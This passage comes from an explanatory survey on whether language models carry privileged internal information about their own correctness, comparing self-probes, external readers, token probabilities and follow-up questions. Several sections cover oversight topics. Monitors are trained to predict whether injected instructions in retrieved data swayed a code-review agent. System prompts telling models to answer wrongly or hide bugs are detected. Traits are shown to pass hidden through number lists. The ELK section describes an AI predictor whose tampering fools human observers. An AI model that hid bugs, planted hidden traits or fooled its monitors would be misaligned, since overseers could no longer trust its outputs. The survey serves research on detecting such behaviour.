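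Ashuach and colleagues consider whether self-probes do better on the disagreements only because those cases are harder. They reply that greater difficulty should lower the performance of both kinds of probe equally, whereas the external probes' performance fell much more. The misleading clue could explain part of that drop. Better evidence against a general difference in representation quality is that each model's own states predicted that model best, so no single model had the best representations for every target.

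The factual advantage was near zero in the early layers and grew with depth, becoming reliably positive starting around layers 10 to 15. Ashuach and colleagues suggest that it reflects how models retrieve facts from memory, which differs between models. To see how much of the signal came from familiar topics, they reduced each question to its names and nouns, in the form "This text discusses ...", and trained new probes on the target's states for this text. On the factual datasets, these probes kept 54 to 75 percent of the original above-chance performance. That performance could still depend partly on private information, since a name may be common in one model's training data and rare in another's.

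In mathematics, self-probes had no advantage even on problems where the models disagreed. On MATH, each pair of models disagreed on more than 2,500 problems, and self-probes trailed the best external probe by 0.004 to 0.011 in the extended comparison. The GSM1K result is less reliable because each pair disagreed on only 142 to 216 problems. On both datasets, the probes read the hidden states before the model had written any working. A solution can run to hundreds of tokens, and the state at the end of the question may hold no trace of an arithmetic slip made halfway through.

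### The first tokens of a solution

In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Kirin (2026) reads the generator's hidden states once the reasoning has begun. The generator is Ouro-RLTT, a looped model with 2.6 billion parameters that runs its 48 layers four times for each token. It solves synthetic logic problems, in which it must decide from a few facts and rules whether a statement is true, false or unknown.

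An earlier version of the test used all the text before the line marked "final answer". Kirin later found that 56 percent of the answers in one set stated the correct conclusion before that line, so the probe might only have been detecting a visible answer. The new test uses the prompt and the first 48 tokens of each solution, and excludes solutions that state an answer within those tokens. On the first set of problems, a probe on the hidden states predicted eventual correctness with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for token confidence, which is based on the log-probabilities of the tokens the model wrote.

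Kirin then fine-tuned two language models to predict correctness from the same text. DeBERTa-v3-large did about as well as the probe, but Qwen2.5-1.5B did much worse. To test the effect of difficulty, Kirin repeated the experiment on 1,164 new problems, all requiring longer proofs, and gave the baseline additional features such as the number of rules and proof length.

| Predictor | First set, all questions | Second set, all questions | Second set, same question |
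|---|---|---|---|
| Token confidence | 0.515 | 0.530 | not reported |
| Token confidence and question features | not reported | 0.681 | 0.52 |
| Probe on hidden states | 0.758 | 0.683 | 0.740 |
| DeBERTa, reading the text | 0.770 | 0.701 | 0.719 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, reading the text | 0.552 | 0.651 | 0.616 |

On the second set, token confidence and the question features together predicted correctness about as well as the hidden states did. Adding the hidden states to this baseline raised the AUROC by 0.053, with a 95 percent interval from −0.006 to 0.109, so it is unclear whether the states added anything. Without the question features in the baseline, the apparent gain was almost three times as large.

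The last column controls for difficulty by comparing correct and wrong solutions to the same problem, from the four Kirin sampled for each. A predictor based only on problem difficulty would score 0.5. The probe ranked the correct solution higher in 74 percent of 73 pairs, so the first 48 tokens produced a signal that was not available from the question alone.

That signal does not seem private, because DeBERTa came close to the probe and a simple classifier based on words and short strings of characters reached 75 percent. Much of the signal may reflect how soon the model will state an answer. In 78 percent of a larger set of 237 pairs, the answer appeared earlier in the wrong solution than in the correct one. The probe ranked 76 percent of those pairs correctly but only 52 percent of the rest.

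Kirin also tested whether the states showed which answer the model was about to give, using a probe trained to predict the model's eventual choice. On solutions that turned out wrong, the probe picked the correct option 70 percent of the time and the model's actual choice only 17 percent. When two solutions to the same problem ended in different options, the probe matched each solution's own choice 54 percent of the time, which is not distinguishable from chance. At this stage, the states revealed more about the correct answer than about the mistake the model was going to make.

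The evidence that the probe and the text readers perform equally well is weaker on the first set. Some solutions give more than one final answer, and when Kirin graded each by its first instead of its last, 77 of 1,745 labels changed. DeBERTa's AUROC fell from 0.770 to 0.523, while the probe's rose to 0.777. With the original labels, the probe also ranked solutions to the same problem better than DeBERTa by 0.096 when Kirin scored the whole first set, but the comparison on held-out pairs was inconclusive. The results may also be specific to this model and task, since the same-question tests were inconclusive on GSM8K and on another version of Ouro.

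### Original computations and replayed ones

An outside model differs from the generator in many ways, including how much it knows. In *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) avoid these differences by using the same model throughout and changing the text it processes. They note that earlier results conflict. Belinda Li and colleagues found that some models could explain their own computations better than outside models could, whereas Karvonen and colleagues found that access to hidden states did not improve predictions of behaviour.

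The target model answers each question twice with A or B, once as written and once with an added hint. In the first task, someone describes a personal conflict and asks whether they were in the wrong. The hint is a sentence such as "I think the author is in the wrong but curious what you think." A case is positive if the model gives the hinted answer only when the hint is present, and negative if it gives that answer both times. Oldfield and colleagues leave out cases where the model does not follow the hint.

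A monitor, a classifier that predicts the model's behaviour, then has access only to the run with the hint. It must predict whether the model would have answered differently without the hint, so it is predicting the model's behaviour on another prompt. In the second task, an agent retrieves a proposed code change and decides whether to accept it. The retrieved data includes an injected instruction to accept the change, and the monitor predicts whether the agent would have rejected the change without that instruction.

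Like KV-PRM, the monitor is an adapter on the target model that becomes active only after the recorded text ends, so the conversation's keys and values stay as the original model computed them. The monitor then processes a question, such as "Would the answer have changed without the hint?", and its score comes from the probability of "Yes". Oldfield and colleagues first checked that it could detect something absent from the text. They added a random vector to the hidden state with a positive or negative sign, and the monitors learned to identify the sign.

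They then trained separate monitors on four versions of each conversation:

- the original conversation
- a paraphrase, with the tool's data in a different format for the code task
- the original words, packed into a single message from the user
- the original conversation with an added system prompt describing it as a replay

Every monitor had to predict the label from the original run. The comparison also includes the model's own reply to the monitoring question without any training, and the answer margin (the difference between the log-probabilities of A and B in the original run). The table gives average AUROC over five training runs.

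| Task and model | Untrained reply | Answer margin | Paraphrase | Single message | System prompt | Original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hints, Qwen3-14B | 0.64 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Hints, Qwen3-32B | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Hints, Gemma-4-12B | 0.71 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Hints, Gemma-4-31B | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Code, Qwen3-14B | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
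| Code, Gemma-4-12B | 0.57 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.80 |

The code task includes only two models because the larger ones either accepted or rejected almost every change. In every row, the monitor trained on the original conversation scored higher than those trained on the three altered versions, but its lead over the best of them was only 0.004 to 0.014. Most of the performance therefore does not require the original computation.

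The original monitor's small lead was fairly consistent. Each row compares it with the three altered versions and the answer margin, and in 21 of the 24 comparisons the 95 percent interval was entirely above zero. The three exceptions were all for Gemma-4-12B. On the hint task, the intervals against the single-message and system-prompt versions included zero. On the code task, where Gemma-4-12B had less than half as much training data as Qwen3-14B, the answer margin did slightly better than the original monitor, though that interval also included zero.

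The original computation mattered more when the model's behaviour depended on wording. In 13 to 18 percent of the hint task's test cases, the original and the paraphrase had different labels. The model followed the hint in both versions, so the labels could differ only if its answer without the hint changed with the phrasing. Every predictor did worse on these cases, and the answer margin's AUROC was up to 0.275 lower than on the other cases. The original monitor had the highest average AUROC on these cases for all four models, often with a larger lead than on the full test set.

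In another test with Qwen3-14B, the monitor had access only to the run without the hint and had to predict whether adding the hint would change the model's answer. The original computation improved these predictions too. The advantage therefore does not depend on observing the model while it follows a hint.

These results compare one run of a model with altered runs of the same model. The system-prompt version contains every word of the original conversation and is processed by the same weights, so its hidden states probably keep most of what is specific to that model. A gain of 0.01 is a reasonable estimate of what the exact run adds, but an outside model might lose much more, or nothing. Even the original monitor trained on states that Oldfield and colleagues had recomputed from the recorded text, and these states worked almost as well as those from the live run. This is further evidence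 that the benefit comes from making information easier to use.

### When an outsider lacks the skill

An outsider may do badly simply because it is not very capable. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) provide an example in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* They asked Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, 1,200 logic questions about whether a conclusion followed from some premises. Half the conclusions were valid, but the model answered "yes" every time, so its answer was correct exactly when the conclusion was valid.

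A probe on the model's own hidden states separated valid conclusions from invalid ones with an AUROC of 0.964. A frozen text encoder, used as an outsider on the same questions, reached only 0.642. A probe on the hidden states of Phi-3.5, a larger model from a different family, reached 0.990, which is higher than the score for the model that had answered the questions. The gap of 0.32 between that model and the encoder is therefore not strong evidence of privileged information, because the logic could be extracted from the text and the encoder failed to do so.

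Kirin's two text readers differ in the same way. If Kirin had tested only Qwen2.5-1.5B on the first set, the probe's lead of 0.206 would have suggested that the visible text lacked the signal. DeBERTa found the signal in the same 48 tokens, which shows that it was available from outside. When an outside model fails, a better model, or the same model with more training, might still succeed.

Villuri and colleagues found a similar problem in ordinary text generation, where ten simple features of the visible answer matched or beat hidden-state probes that had to generalise to new data. Comparisons in both directions, as in Ashuach and colleagues' factual tests, partly guard against differences in skill, because a weak outsider should do poorly on every target. These comparisons don't rule out that an outsider could learn which facts the generator knows from a longer record of its answers.

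### Three readings of the evidence

The results support three different views of privileged information, and each has at least one result against it.

| Reading | Main support | Main result against it |
|---|---|---|
| Models have no privileged information about their correctness | In Xiao and colleagues, Qwen predicted Llama's correctness at least as well as Llama did | In Ashuach and colleagues, each model's own states worked best on factual disagreements |
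| Models have it in general, but agreement hides it | The factual gap appeared for all three models once the test covered only disagreements | No gap appeared on MATH, despite thousands of disagreements |
| Models have it only for facts they recall from memory | The gap appeared for factual questions but not for mathematics | In Oldfield and colleagues, original states improved predictions about moral judgements and code review |

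The first reading is wrong if it means a model has no privileged information at all, but for predicting correctness it is close to right in practice. On a typical mix of questions, a good outsider predicts a model's correctness about as well as a probe on the model's own states. The gap on factual questions is consistent across models, but it appears on only about a fifth of the questions, and there the self-probe is barely better than chance. MMLU includes many factual questions, so the slight self-prediction advantage in Xiao and colleagues' question-only results fits a small effect of this kind.

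The MATH result is strong evidence against the second reading for states at the end of the question. It is weaker evidence about states during the solution, when a model may have made an error that another model would not. Kirin's same-question test covers that stage, but it uses text readers as the outsiders and has too few errors on GSM8K to be conclusive for mathematics.

The evidence against the third reading is weaker, because Oldfield and colleagues did not test an outside model. Their gain might come from states that represent the exact wording more accurately, and another capable model could get the same benefit by reading the original conversation. Still, neither of their tasks is mainly about recalling facts, and both concern how the model would behave on a different prompt. Privileged information is plausible in these tasks because the label depends on the model's own dispositions,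 so an outsider cannot find it by working out the right answer.

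## Outputs that reveal more than one text

In the example of the recalled or guessed fact, the best possible verifier was right 60 percent of the time because it had only the tone of a single answer. It could do better without access to hidden states if the generator released more output, such as further answers, token probabilities, or replies to other questions. The data processing inequality would still hold, with this extra output included in *O*.

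### Asking the same question many times

Suppose the generator answers the question 20 times. It either recalls the fact every time or guesses every time, and *S* records which. As before, each answer sounds confident with probability 0.9 if the generator recalls the fact and 0.7 if it guesses, independently of the other answers.

A generator sounds confident with probability 0.9 when it recalls the fact and 0.7 when it guesses. Each confident answer therefore multiplies the odds of recall by 0.9/0.7, or about 1.29, and each hesitant answer multiplies them by 0.1/0.3, or about 0.33. If recall and guessing are equally likely at the start, the odds favour recall when at least 17 of the 20 answers sound confident. A generator that recalls the fact gives at least 17 confident answers with probability 0.867, and one that guesses gives fewer than 17 with probability 0.893, so the best verifier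 is right about 88 percent of the time. It would be right 71 percent of the time with five answers and more than 99 percent with 100.

This works only because all 20 answers share the same *S*. If the generator recalled or guessed afresh each time, the other 19 answers would reveal nothing about which it did in the first, and the verifier would be back at 60 percent for that answer. It could still learn how often the generator recalls the fact.

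In a real language model, the hidden states at the end of the question depend only on the prompt and the weights, so they are the same in every run and repeated sampling can build up evidence about them. The states halfway through a solution also depend on the tokens sampled so far, so an arithmetic slip in one solution may not occur in the others.

Even unlimited sampling reveals only how probable each answer to that prompt is. If the generator sounded confident 80 percent of the time whether it recalled or guessed, and its answers did not otherwise differ between the two cases, a million answers would reveal no more about *S* than one. Limited sampling can also miss rare answers, since an answer with a probability of 0.1 percent has a 37 percent chance of never appearing in 1,000 samples.

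### Answers that sampling misses

*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models hold factual knowledge that does not show up in their outputs. To measure knowledge of a fact, it pairs each correct answer with each incorrect one and calculates the share of pairs in which a scorer ranks the correct answer higher. An external scorer can use only the model's token probabilities, while an internal scorer can also use hidden states. A model has hidden knowledge if some internal scorer ranks answers better than every external one.

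The researchers sampled 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 questions from Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. The questions were about people's spouses, product manufacturers, record labels and book authors. For the 64 percent of questions where the reference answer did not appear among the samples, the researchers added it to the candidates.

Their internal scorer was a linear probe on the model's hidden state after it had processed the question and a candidate answer. They compared it with three external scorers: the probability of generating the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and the probability that the model would reply "True" when asked whether the answer was correct. The probe ranked answers better than all three in each of the 12 combinations of model and question type. Its average relative advantage over the best external scorer was 40 percent, ranging from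 14 percent for Llama to 57 percent for Gemma.

One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus that shares part of its name with a BMW engine. Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and "Volvo Buses" close to zero, and never produced "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts. The probe scored "Volvo Buses" at 0.465 and "BMW" at 0.024.

For 9 percent of questions, the probe ranked the reference answer above every wrong candidate even though the model had produced no correct answer in 1,000 attempts. The share was 7.2 percent under a stricter count that also required the model to give the reference answer a probability below 1 percent.

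Best-of-N selection is limited because a verifier can choose only from the candidates it is given. On average, the models' default answers were correct for 21.2 percent of questions. Choosing the most probable of 1,000 samples raised this to 22.3 percent, and choosing with the probe raised it to 23.7 percent. When the reference answer was added to the candidates, the probe reached 32.0 percent.

The evidence that sampling misses this knowledge is stronger than the evidence that outputs lack it. Gekhman and colleagues' definition requires the probe to beat every external scorer, but they tried only three and trained none of them, while they trained the probe on labelled answers. In every setting, the best external scorer was the one that asked the model to judge a given answer, so asking a different question revealed knowledge that sampling did not.

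### What token probabilities reveal

Some services release token probabilities along with the text. The model computes these probabilities from scores, which are its last hidden state *h* times a fixed matrix *W*, so the scores contain a transformed copy of *h*.

Suppose the hidden state in the cookie problem has only two numbers, *h* = (3, 2), and the columns of *W* are (1, 1) for the token 6, (1, 0) for the token 8 and (0, 1) for the token 5. The token 6 then has a score of 3 + 2 = 5, the token 8 has a score of 3 and the token 5 has a score of 2, as in the original example. Anyone who knows *W* can calculate *h* from these scores.

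The probabilities are also enough to recover *h*. Adding the same amount to every score leaves the softmax unchanged, so probabilities reveal only the differences between scores. Here the logarithm of 0.844/0.114 is 2, which is both the difference between the scores of 6 and 8 and the second number in *h*. The logarithm of 0.844/0.042 is 3, which is the first number.

If *h* has *d* numbers and *W* has rank *d*, the full set of scores determines *h*. For the probabilities to determine *h*, the differences between the columns of *W* must have rank *d*. Someone who doesn't know *W* can collect scores for many texts, find the *d*-dimensional space they occupy, and describe each set of scores with *d* numbers. These numbers are *h* multiplied by an unknown invertible matrix. A linear probe can work equally well on them, because its learned weights can compensate for the matrix.

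Many models normalise the last hidden state before multiplying it by *W*. In these models, the scores determine the normalised vector but not the original vector's overall size. The scores also give direct access to only the last layer, and SWIFT did worse on MATH when it used only the scores than when it used every layer.

Much more is lost when a service releases only a few probabilities. If the last hidden state has 4,096 numbers, 20 probabilities give at most 20 equations for them. That leaves at least 4,076 dimensions undetermined for anyone who cannot recompute the state from the text.

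### Detecting wrong answers from probabilities

A verifier may not need most of the hidden state to judge whether an answer is correct. In *Beyond Next Token Probabilities*, Bar-Shalom, Frasca and colleagues (2026) trained a small network, LOS-Net, to detect wrong answers from probabilities alone. For each token in the answer, LOS-Net receives the 1,000 largest probabilities in descending order, and the probability and rank of the token the generator chose.

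The full list of probabilities helps because the chosen token's probability can be ambiguous. If it is 0.5, the generator may have put the other half on one alternative or spread it over many unlikely tokens. Sorting removes the tokens' identities, so LOS-Net cannot determine what the answer says or reconstruct the hidden state by inverting *W*.

The table compares its AUROC with those of semantic entropy, a similar network that is given only the chosen tokens' probabilities and ranks, and a probe on hidden states. HotpotQA contains factual questions, IMDB contains film reviews to classify as positive or not, and Movies contains questions about film roles.

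| Generator and dataset | Semantic entropy | Chosen tokens only | LOS-Net | Probe on hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, HotpotQA | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Mistral-7B, IMDB | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Mistral-7B, Movies | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Llama-3-8B, HotpotQA | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Llama-3-8B, IMDB | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| Llama-3-8B, Movies | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.78 |

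LOS-Net was clearly better than the probe on IMDB, clearly worse on HotpotQA with Llama, and about equal in the other three cases. These scores cover answers to different questions, so they may partly reflect which questions are easy.

Bar-Shalom and colleagues then gave LOS-Net fewer probabilities. With Mistral on HotpotQA, using just the ten largest, which made up 99.5 percent of the total probability on average, lowered its AUROC only from 0.729 to 0.718. Ten probabilities reveal almost nothing about most directions in the hidden state, so LOS-Net evidently predicted correctness without information about them.

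LOS-Net also predicted whether a generator's training data had included a given book. Its AUROC was 0.89 to 0.96 across four generators, compared with 0.75 to 0.88 for the same kind of network given only the chosen tokens' probabilities and ranks. So whole distributions can reveal facts about a generator's training data as well as the quality of its answers.

### What an exact distribution determines

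To someone who has the weights, a single exact next-token distribution reveals much more than one text does. Nikolaou and colleagues proved that different texts almost always lead to different final hidden states. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) extends this result to output distributions. The softmax loses some information about the hidden state, but the probability that two different texts produce exactly the same distribution is still zero.

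The proof needs only a small change because the last normalisation, the matrix and the softmax are smooth functions of the kind the original proof covers.

An exact distribution therefore identifies the whole preceding text, including any secret system prompt. In the earlier example, the generator answers 6 whether its system prompt describes a child or an examiner, but the probability of 6 might be 0.8438 with one prompt and 0.8441 with the other. Someone with the weights could in principle try every system prompt until the probabilities matched, then recompute all the hidden states.

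The theorem does not establish how different the two distributions are. Rounding can hide a small difference, and estimating a probability to four decimal places by sampling takes tens of millions of answers. There are also far too many possible prompts to test one by one. But Hu and colleagues note that other researchers have trained models that often recover a prompt from output probabilities, so useful recovery doesn't always require an exhaustive search.

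### When equal outputs imply related hidden states

A verifier without the generator's weights might instead train its own model to imitate the generator's outputs. *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (Roeder, Metz and Kingma, 2020) proves that a perfect imitation would also reproduce the generator's last hidden state, up to a linear map.

Let *f*(*x*) be one model's last hidden state after a text *x*, and let *g*(*a*) be the column of *W* for a token *a*. The model's score for *a* is the product *f*(*x*)·*g*(*a*), and the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of two tokens is the difference between their scores. If a second model with functions *f*′ and *g*′ gives every token the same probability, then for any two tokens *a* and *b*

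*f*′(*x*)·(*g*′(*a*) − *g*′(*b*)) = *f*(*x*)·(*g*(*a*) − *g*(*b*))

Suppose both hidden states have *M* numbers. Choose *M* pairs of tokens and write the differences between their columns as the columns of two square matrices, *L* for the first model and *L*′ for the second. Then *f*′(*x*)*L*′ = *f*(*x*)*L*, and if both matrices are invertible

*f*′(*x*) = *f*(*x*)*LL*′⁻¹

The matrix *LL*′⁻¹ is the same for every text. In the cookie example, a second model could have the hidden state (6, 2) instead of (3, 2), with the first number in each column of *W* halved. Its scores would still be 5, 3 and 2, and doubling the first number in the original model's hidden state would give the second model's hidden state.

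For *L* and *L*′ to be invertible, there must be at least *M* + 1 tokens with sufficiently varied columns, and language models usually have far more tokens than that. If both matrices are invertible, any linear probe on the first model's last layer would have an exact counterpart on the second. The theorem does not cover earlier layers, which two models could use quite differently and still produce the same probabilities.

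Roeder and colleagues also trained pairs of models separately on the same data. For a pair of word-prediction models with two-dimensional hidden states, a linear map made the two sets of states nearly coincide. The match improved with more data, larger networks and longer training.

The theorem requires the probabilities to be exactly equal, but training makes them only approximately equal. Suppose a generator's hidden state has an extra number that is 10 if the generator recalled a fact and 0 if it guessed, and one-thousandth of this number is added to the score of the token 6. Recall then raises the score from 5 to 5.01 and the probability from 0.844 to about 0.845. An imitator that always leaves the extra number at 0 would match the generator's outputs almost perfectly. A probe could read *S* without error from the generator's last layer, but the imitator's last layer would contain no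 information about it.

It would take about 1.2 million sampled answers to tell the two cases apart with 98 percent accuracy. Ordinary training would do little to correct the imitator, because the mistake hardly affects its average loss. Rare tokens cause a similar problem. If one model gives a token a probability of one in a million and another gives it one in a billion, the difference hardly affects the text they produce, but it changes the token's score relative to the others by about 6.9. A difference of that size can correspond to a large change in the hidden state.

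### Follow-up questions

A verifier can also ask the generator about its answer. In *Predicting the Performance of Black-box Language Models with Follow-up Queries*, Sam, Finzi and Kolter (2025) asked a model roughly 50 yes-or-no questions after each answer, such as "Do you think your answer is correct?" They trained a linear classifier to predict whether the original answer was right from the probability of "yes" on each follow-up question. The classifier's inputs also included the model's stated confidence before and after answering and, for multiple-choice questions, the probability of each option.

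The table compares the classifier's AUROC with that of a linear classifier on the last token's hidden state, for two Llama 3 models. Natural Questions and SQuAD require free-form answers, while the other datasets have a fixed set of options.

| Dataset | 8B: hidden state | 8B: follow-ups | 70B: hidden state | 70B: follow-ups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.652 | 0.948 | 0.712 | 0.953 |
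| SQuAD | 0.699 | 0.949 | 0.707 | 0.894 |
| BoolQ | 0.786 | 0.840 | 0.865 | 0.901 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.891 | 0.833 | 0.948 | 0.964 |
| WinoGrande | 0.593 | 0.533 | 0.551 | 0.545 |
| HaluEval | 0.605 | 0.678 | 0.597 | 0.600 |
| DHate (hate speech) | 0.978 | 0.858 | 1.000 | 0.790 |

When a 3-billion-parameter model is included, the follow-up questions did better in 12 of 21 comparisons. They did better in every comparison on the free-form datasets and worse in every one on WinoGrande and DHate. The perfect score on DHate may reflect a shortcut. For example, if a model gives nearly the same answer every time, predicting whether it is correct amounts to predicting the dataset's label, as in Villuri and colleagues' logic questions.

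A model's replies can predict whether its answer is correct better than its hidden states can. Each reply comes from a new computation in which the generator processes its own answer together with a question about it, and this can make information about correctness easier to extract than it was from the single vector given to the hidden-state classifier. A linear classifier with about 50 inputs is also less prone to overfitting than one with thousands. Sam and colleagues did not test a hidden-state verifier that reads many layers or tokens, so the comparison doesn't show how well a stronger one would do.

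The advantage was smaller on models available only through a service. On Natural Questions, follow-ups scored 0.676 for GPT-3.5 and 0.678 for GPT-4o-mini, below semantic entropy's 0.706 and 0.688. Follow-ups scored higher than semantic entropy on the mathematics problems in GSM8K, with 0.775 and 0.732 compared with 0.750 and 0.555.

If a service doesn't release probabilities, the verifier can ask each follow-up several times and count how often the reply is "yes". With GPT-3.5 on HaluEval, this lowered the AUROC by less than 0.02. Unrelated text also worked as prompts, though follow-up questions generally worked better. The classifier therefore only needs the replies to vary with correctness in a consistent way, even if the generator's reports about itself aren't honest or accurate.

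Follow-ups can also reveal facts about the generator that an answer may leave out, such as which of several possible models wrote it. Sam and colleagues could distinguish GPT-4o-mini from three other models with an AUROC of 0.998. They also detected system prompts that told a model to answer questions wrongly, with 87 to 93 percent accuracy, or to hide bugs in code, with 99 to 100 percent accuracy. The question-answering test used only three harmful and three helpful system prompts, so it's unclear how well the method would work on unfamiliar ones.

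### Traits hidden in ordinary text

A large collection of outputs can reveal something about the generator that no person reading it would notice. Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. A "teacher" model receives a system prompt telling it that it loves cats, and then continues lists of three-digit numbers. Researchers discard any output that contains anything other than numbers and separators. They then fine-tune a "student", usually a copy of the original model without the system prompt, on the remaining 10,000 or so lists. In some cases, the student names cats as its favourite animal far more often than it did before fine-tuning.

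The system prompt slightly changes the probability of each digit, and fine-tuning adjusts the student's weights to reproduce those changes. If the student started with the same weights as the teacher, this adjustment can also reproduce the teacher's preference. The effect is most consistent when teacher and student come from the same model, although Hu and colleagues cite work in which traits passed between different models when the prompts covered many subjects.

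Nief and colleagues found that the effect is fragile. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B with LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and trains a small added matrix, whose rank limits how complex the change can be. In the test of a preference for wolves, the student named wolves in 8.9 percent of answers before training. After training, the rate was 1.0 percent at rank 2, 50.4 percent at rank 32 and 10.3 percent at rank 512. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. It mostly disappeared when they removed the standard system prompt used during training, which lowered the rate at rank 32 from 50.4 to 12.9 percent.

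A student that doesn't pick up the trait could mean that the numbers don't contain it, or that training failed to extract it. Hu and colleagues provide evidence for the second explanation. They keep the model's weights fixed and search for the system prompt that makes the lists of numbers most probable. If *s*\* is the teacher's prompt and *s* is a candidate, the expected loss for a request *x* is

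H(*p*(·|*x*, *s*\*)) + D(*p*(·|*x*, *s*\*) ‖ *p*(·|*x*, *s*))

The first term is the entropy of the teacher's outputs, which doesn't depend on the candidate. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the candidate's distribution is from the teacher's and is zero only when the two are equal. Since different prompts almost always give different distributions, only the teacher's own prompt reaches the minimum. This assumes unlimited, unfiltered data sampled directly from the teacher's probabilities.

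The SALVE method first uses gradient descent to find 128 vectors that work well in place of the system prompt's tokens. It then has the model write out its system prompt sentence by sentence, keeping the versions that best predict the numbers. In tests with four animals, 18 of the 20 prompts that SALVE recovered named the right animal. GPT-5.4-mini also proposed prompts, using examples from the data and the scores of earlier attempts, but none of its 20 final prompts named the animal.

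SALVE also recovered the animal from data generated by two Llama 3 models, even though students trained on that data in the usual way barely changed their preferences. The Llama students began to pick up the preference when Hu and colleagues trained only the vectors that represent each token, or added 16 meaningless tokens to the system prompt. Training only the token vectors doesn't use LoRA, so that result weakens the claim that subliminal learning is an artifact of LoRA. SALVE was much less reliable when the researchers created the preference by adding a vector to the teacher's hidden states instead of using a prompt.

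A text verifier with access to the generator's weights can therefore find a trait that it would miss in the same text without them. The number of outputs also matters. When Hu and colleagues replaced more and more of the 10,000 lists with unrelated numbers, SALVE recovered the animal less often, and the students' preferences weakened at about the same point.

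## Different internal states behind the same output

Seeing more outputs helps a verifier tell internal states apart only if those states lead to different outputs. If a generator is just as likely to give each answer when it guesses as when it recalls a fact, the verifier can't tell which happened, however many answers it sees.

Two possibilities *a* and *b* are observationally equivalent for a scorer if everything it can observe has the same probability under both:

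P(*O*|*a*, *x*) = P(*O*|*b*, *x*) for every query *x* that the scorer can make

If two internal states of one generator, or two different generators, produce the same distribution of outputs, any score computed from those outputs also has the same distribution in both cases, however large the scorer is and however many answers it collects.

Whether two networks are equivalent depends on what the scorer can see. In the cookie example, a network with the hidden state (3, 2) gives every token the same probability as a rescaled network with the hidden state (6, 2). A scorer that sees only text or token probabilities cannot tell which network wrote an answer, but one that reads the last layer can. This difference is harmless, but it would matter more if one of two networks with the same token probabilities represented its answer as false and the other did not.

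### Two reporters that earn the same reward

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an imaginary building called the SmartVault, where an AI system operates the machinery that protects a diamond. The system's predictor takes camera footage and a proposed sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. The system chooses actions whose predicted footage looks good to people. Some action sequences are too complicated for people to follow, and some would replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera.

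To predict the footage correctly after tampering, the predictor must represent the tampering in some form. Christiano and colleagues therefore add a reporter, a second output component that answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" The reporter shares the predictor's internal computation, so it has access to the predictor's hidden states. People train it on situations simple enough that they can be sure of the answer.

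Two different reporters would do perfectly in this training. A direct translator converts the predictor's representation into an answer. For example, if the predictor records what is at every point in space, the translator finds the diamond's position and checks whether it is inside the vault. A human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the actions and the footage alone. The two give different answers when tampering would fool a person.

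A small example shows why training does not choose between them. Suppose the hidden state contains two numbers: *r* is 1 if the diamond is really in the room, and *v* is 1 if the footage shows it there. The reporter's answer is

*wr* + (1 − *w*)*v*

In every labelled case *r* and *v* are equal, so the reporter's answer and loss are the same for any value of *w*, and adding more cases of the same kind would not change this. A reporter with *w* = 1 is a direct translator, and one with *w* = 0 is a human simulator. After successful tampering, *r* is 0 and *v* is 1, so the translator answers 0 and the simulator answers 1.

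A reporter that saw only the footage could never be a direct translator, because it would have to give the same answer for the same footage. Access to hidden states makes a direct translator possible, but training on the labels doesn't ensure that the reporter becomes one. If people mislabel some of the training cases, the labels can even favour the human simulator, which gets a lower loss by reproducing their mistakes.

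Hidden-state verifiers have the same problem when their labels come from people or models that judge only the text. Such a verifier could learn to predict whether graders will accept an answer rather than whether it is correct. Most of the mathematics experiments avoid this by taking their labels from reference answers.

### Attempts to separate the reporters

Better labels are one way to separate the reporters. Christiano and colleagues suggest having a person plan the tampering and then label the case, since that person knows what happened even if other people are fooled. A reporter that simulates an ordinary observer would then fail. But a reporter could simulate an extremely careful observer who checks for every trick a human might think of. It would pass the training and still miss tampering that relies on physics no human understands. AI assistants could teach people more physics, but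 training a predictor might discover useful patterns much more efficiently than any process that also explains them.

Another approach penalises features of the human simulator's computation, such as its complexity. This might favour the translator, which needs only definitions of a few concepts, over the simulator, which needs a model of how people reason about the whole scene. The penalty stops working if the predictor is so large and unfamiliar that translating it is more complex than simulating human reasoning.

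A simulator also depends on the predicted footage, which the predictor computes last. Christiano and colleagues considered penalising reporters that rely on late stages of the computation. In their counterexample, a robber rigs the camera first and steals the diamond only if no one will notice. Once the camera is rigged, it is clear that people will believe the diamond is safe before it is clear whether the robber will take it. A reporter penalised for relying on late stages would therefore say that the diamond is safe.

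The Alignment Research Center, which published the work, then offered prizes for solutions. According to the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, it received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes, but it had a counterexample to every main type of proposal. Several would have changed how the reporter uses hidden states:

- One type rewards reporters whose answers vary even when the footage is the same. But a reporter could use the hidden state as a source of random numbers and choose any story that fits the footage.
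- Another gives each reporter a random part of the hidden state, in the hope that some parts allow translation but not simulation. If simulation needs far less information, almost every part that allows translation will allow simulation too.
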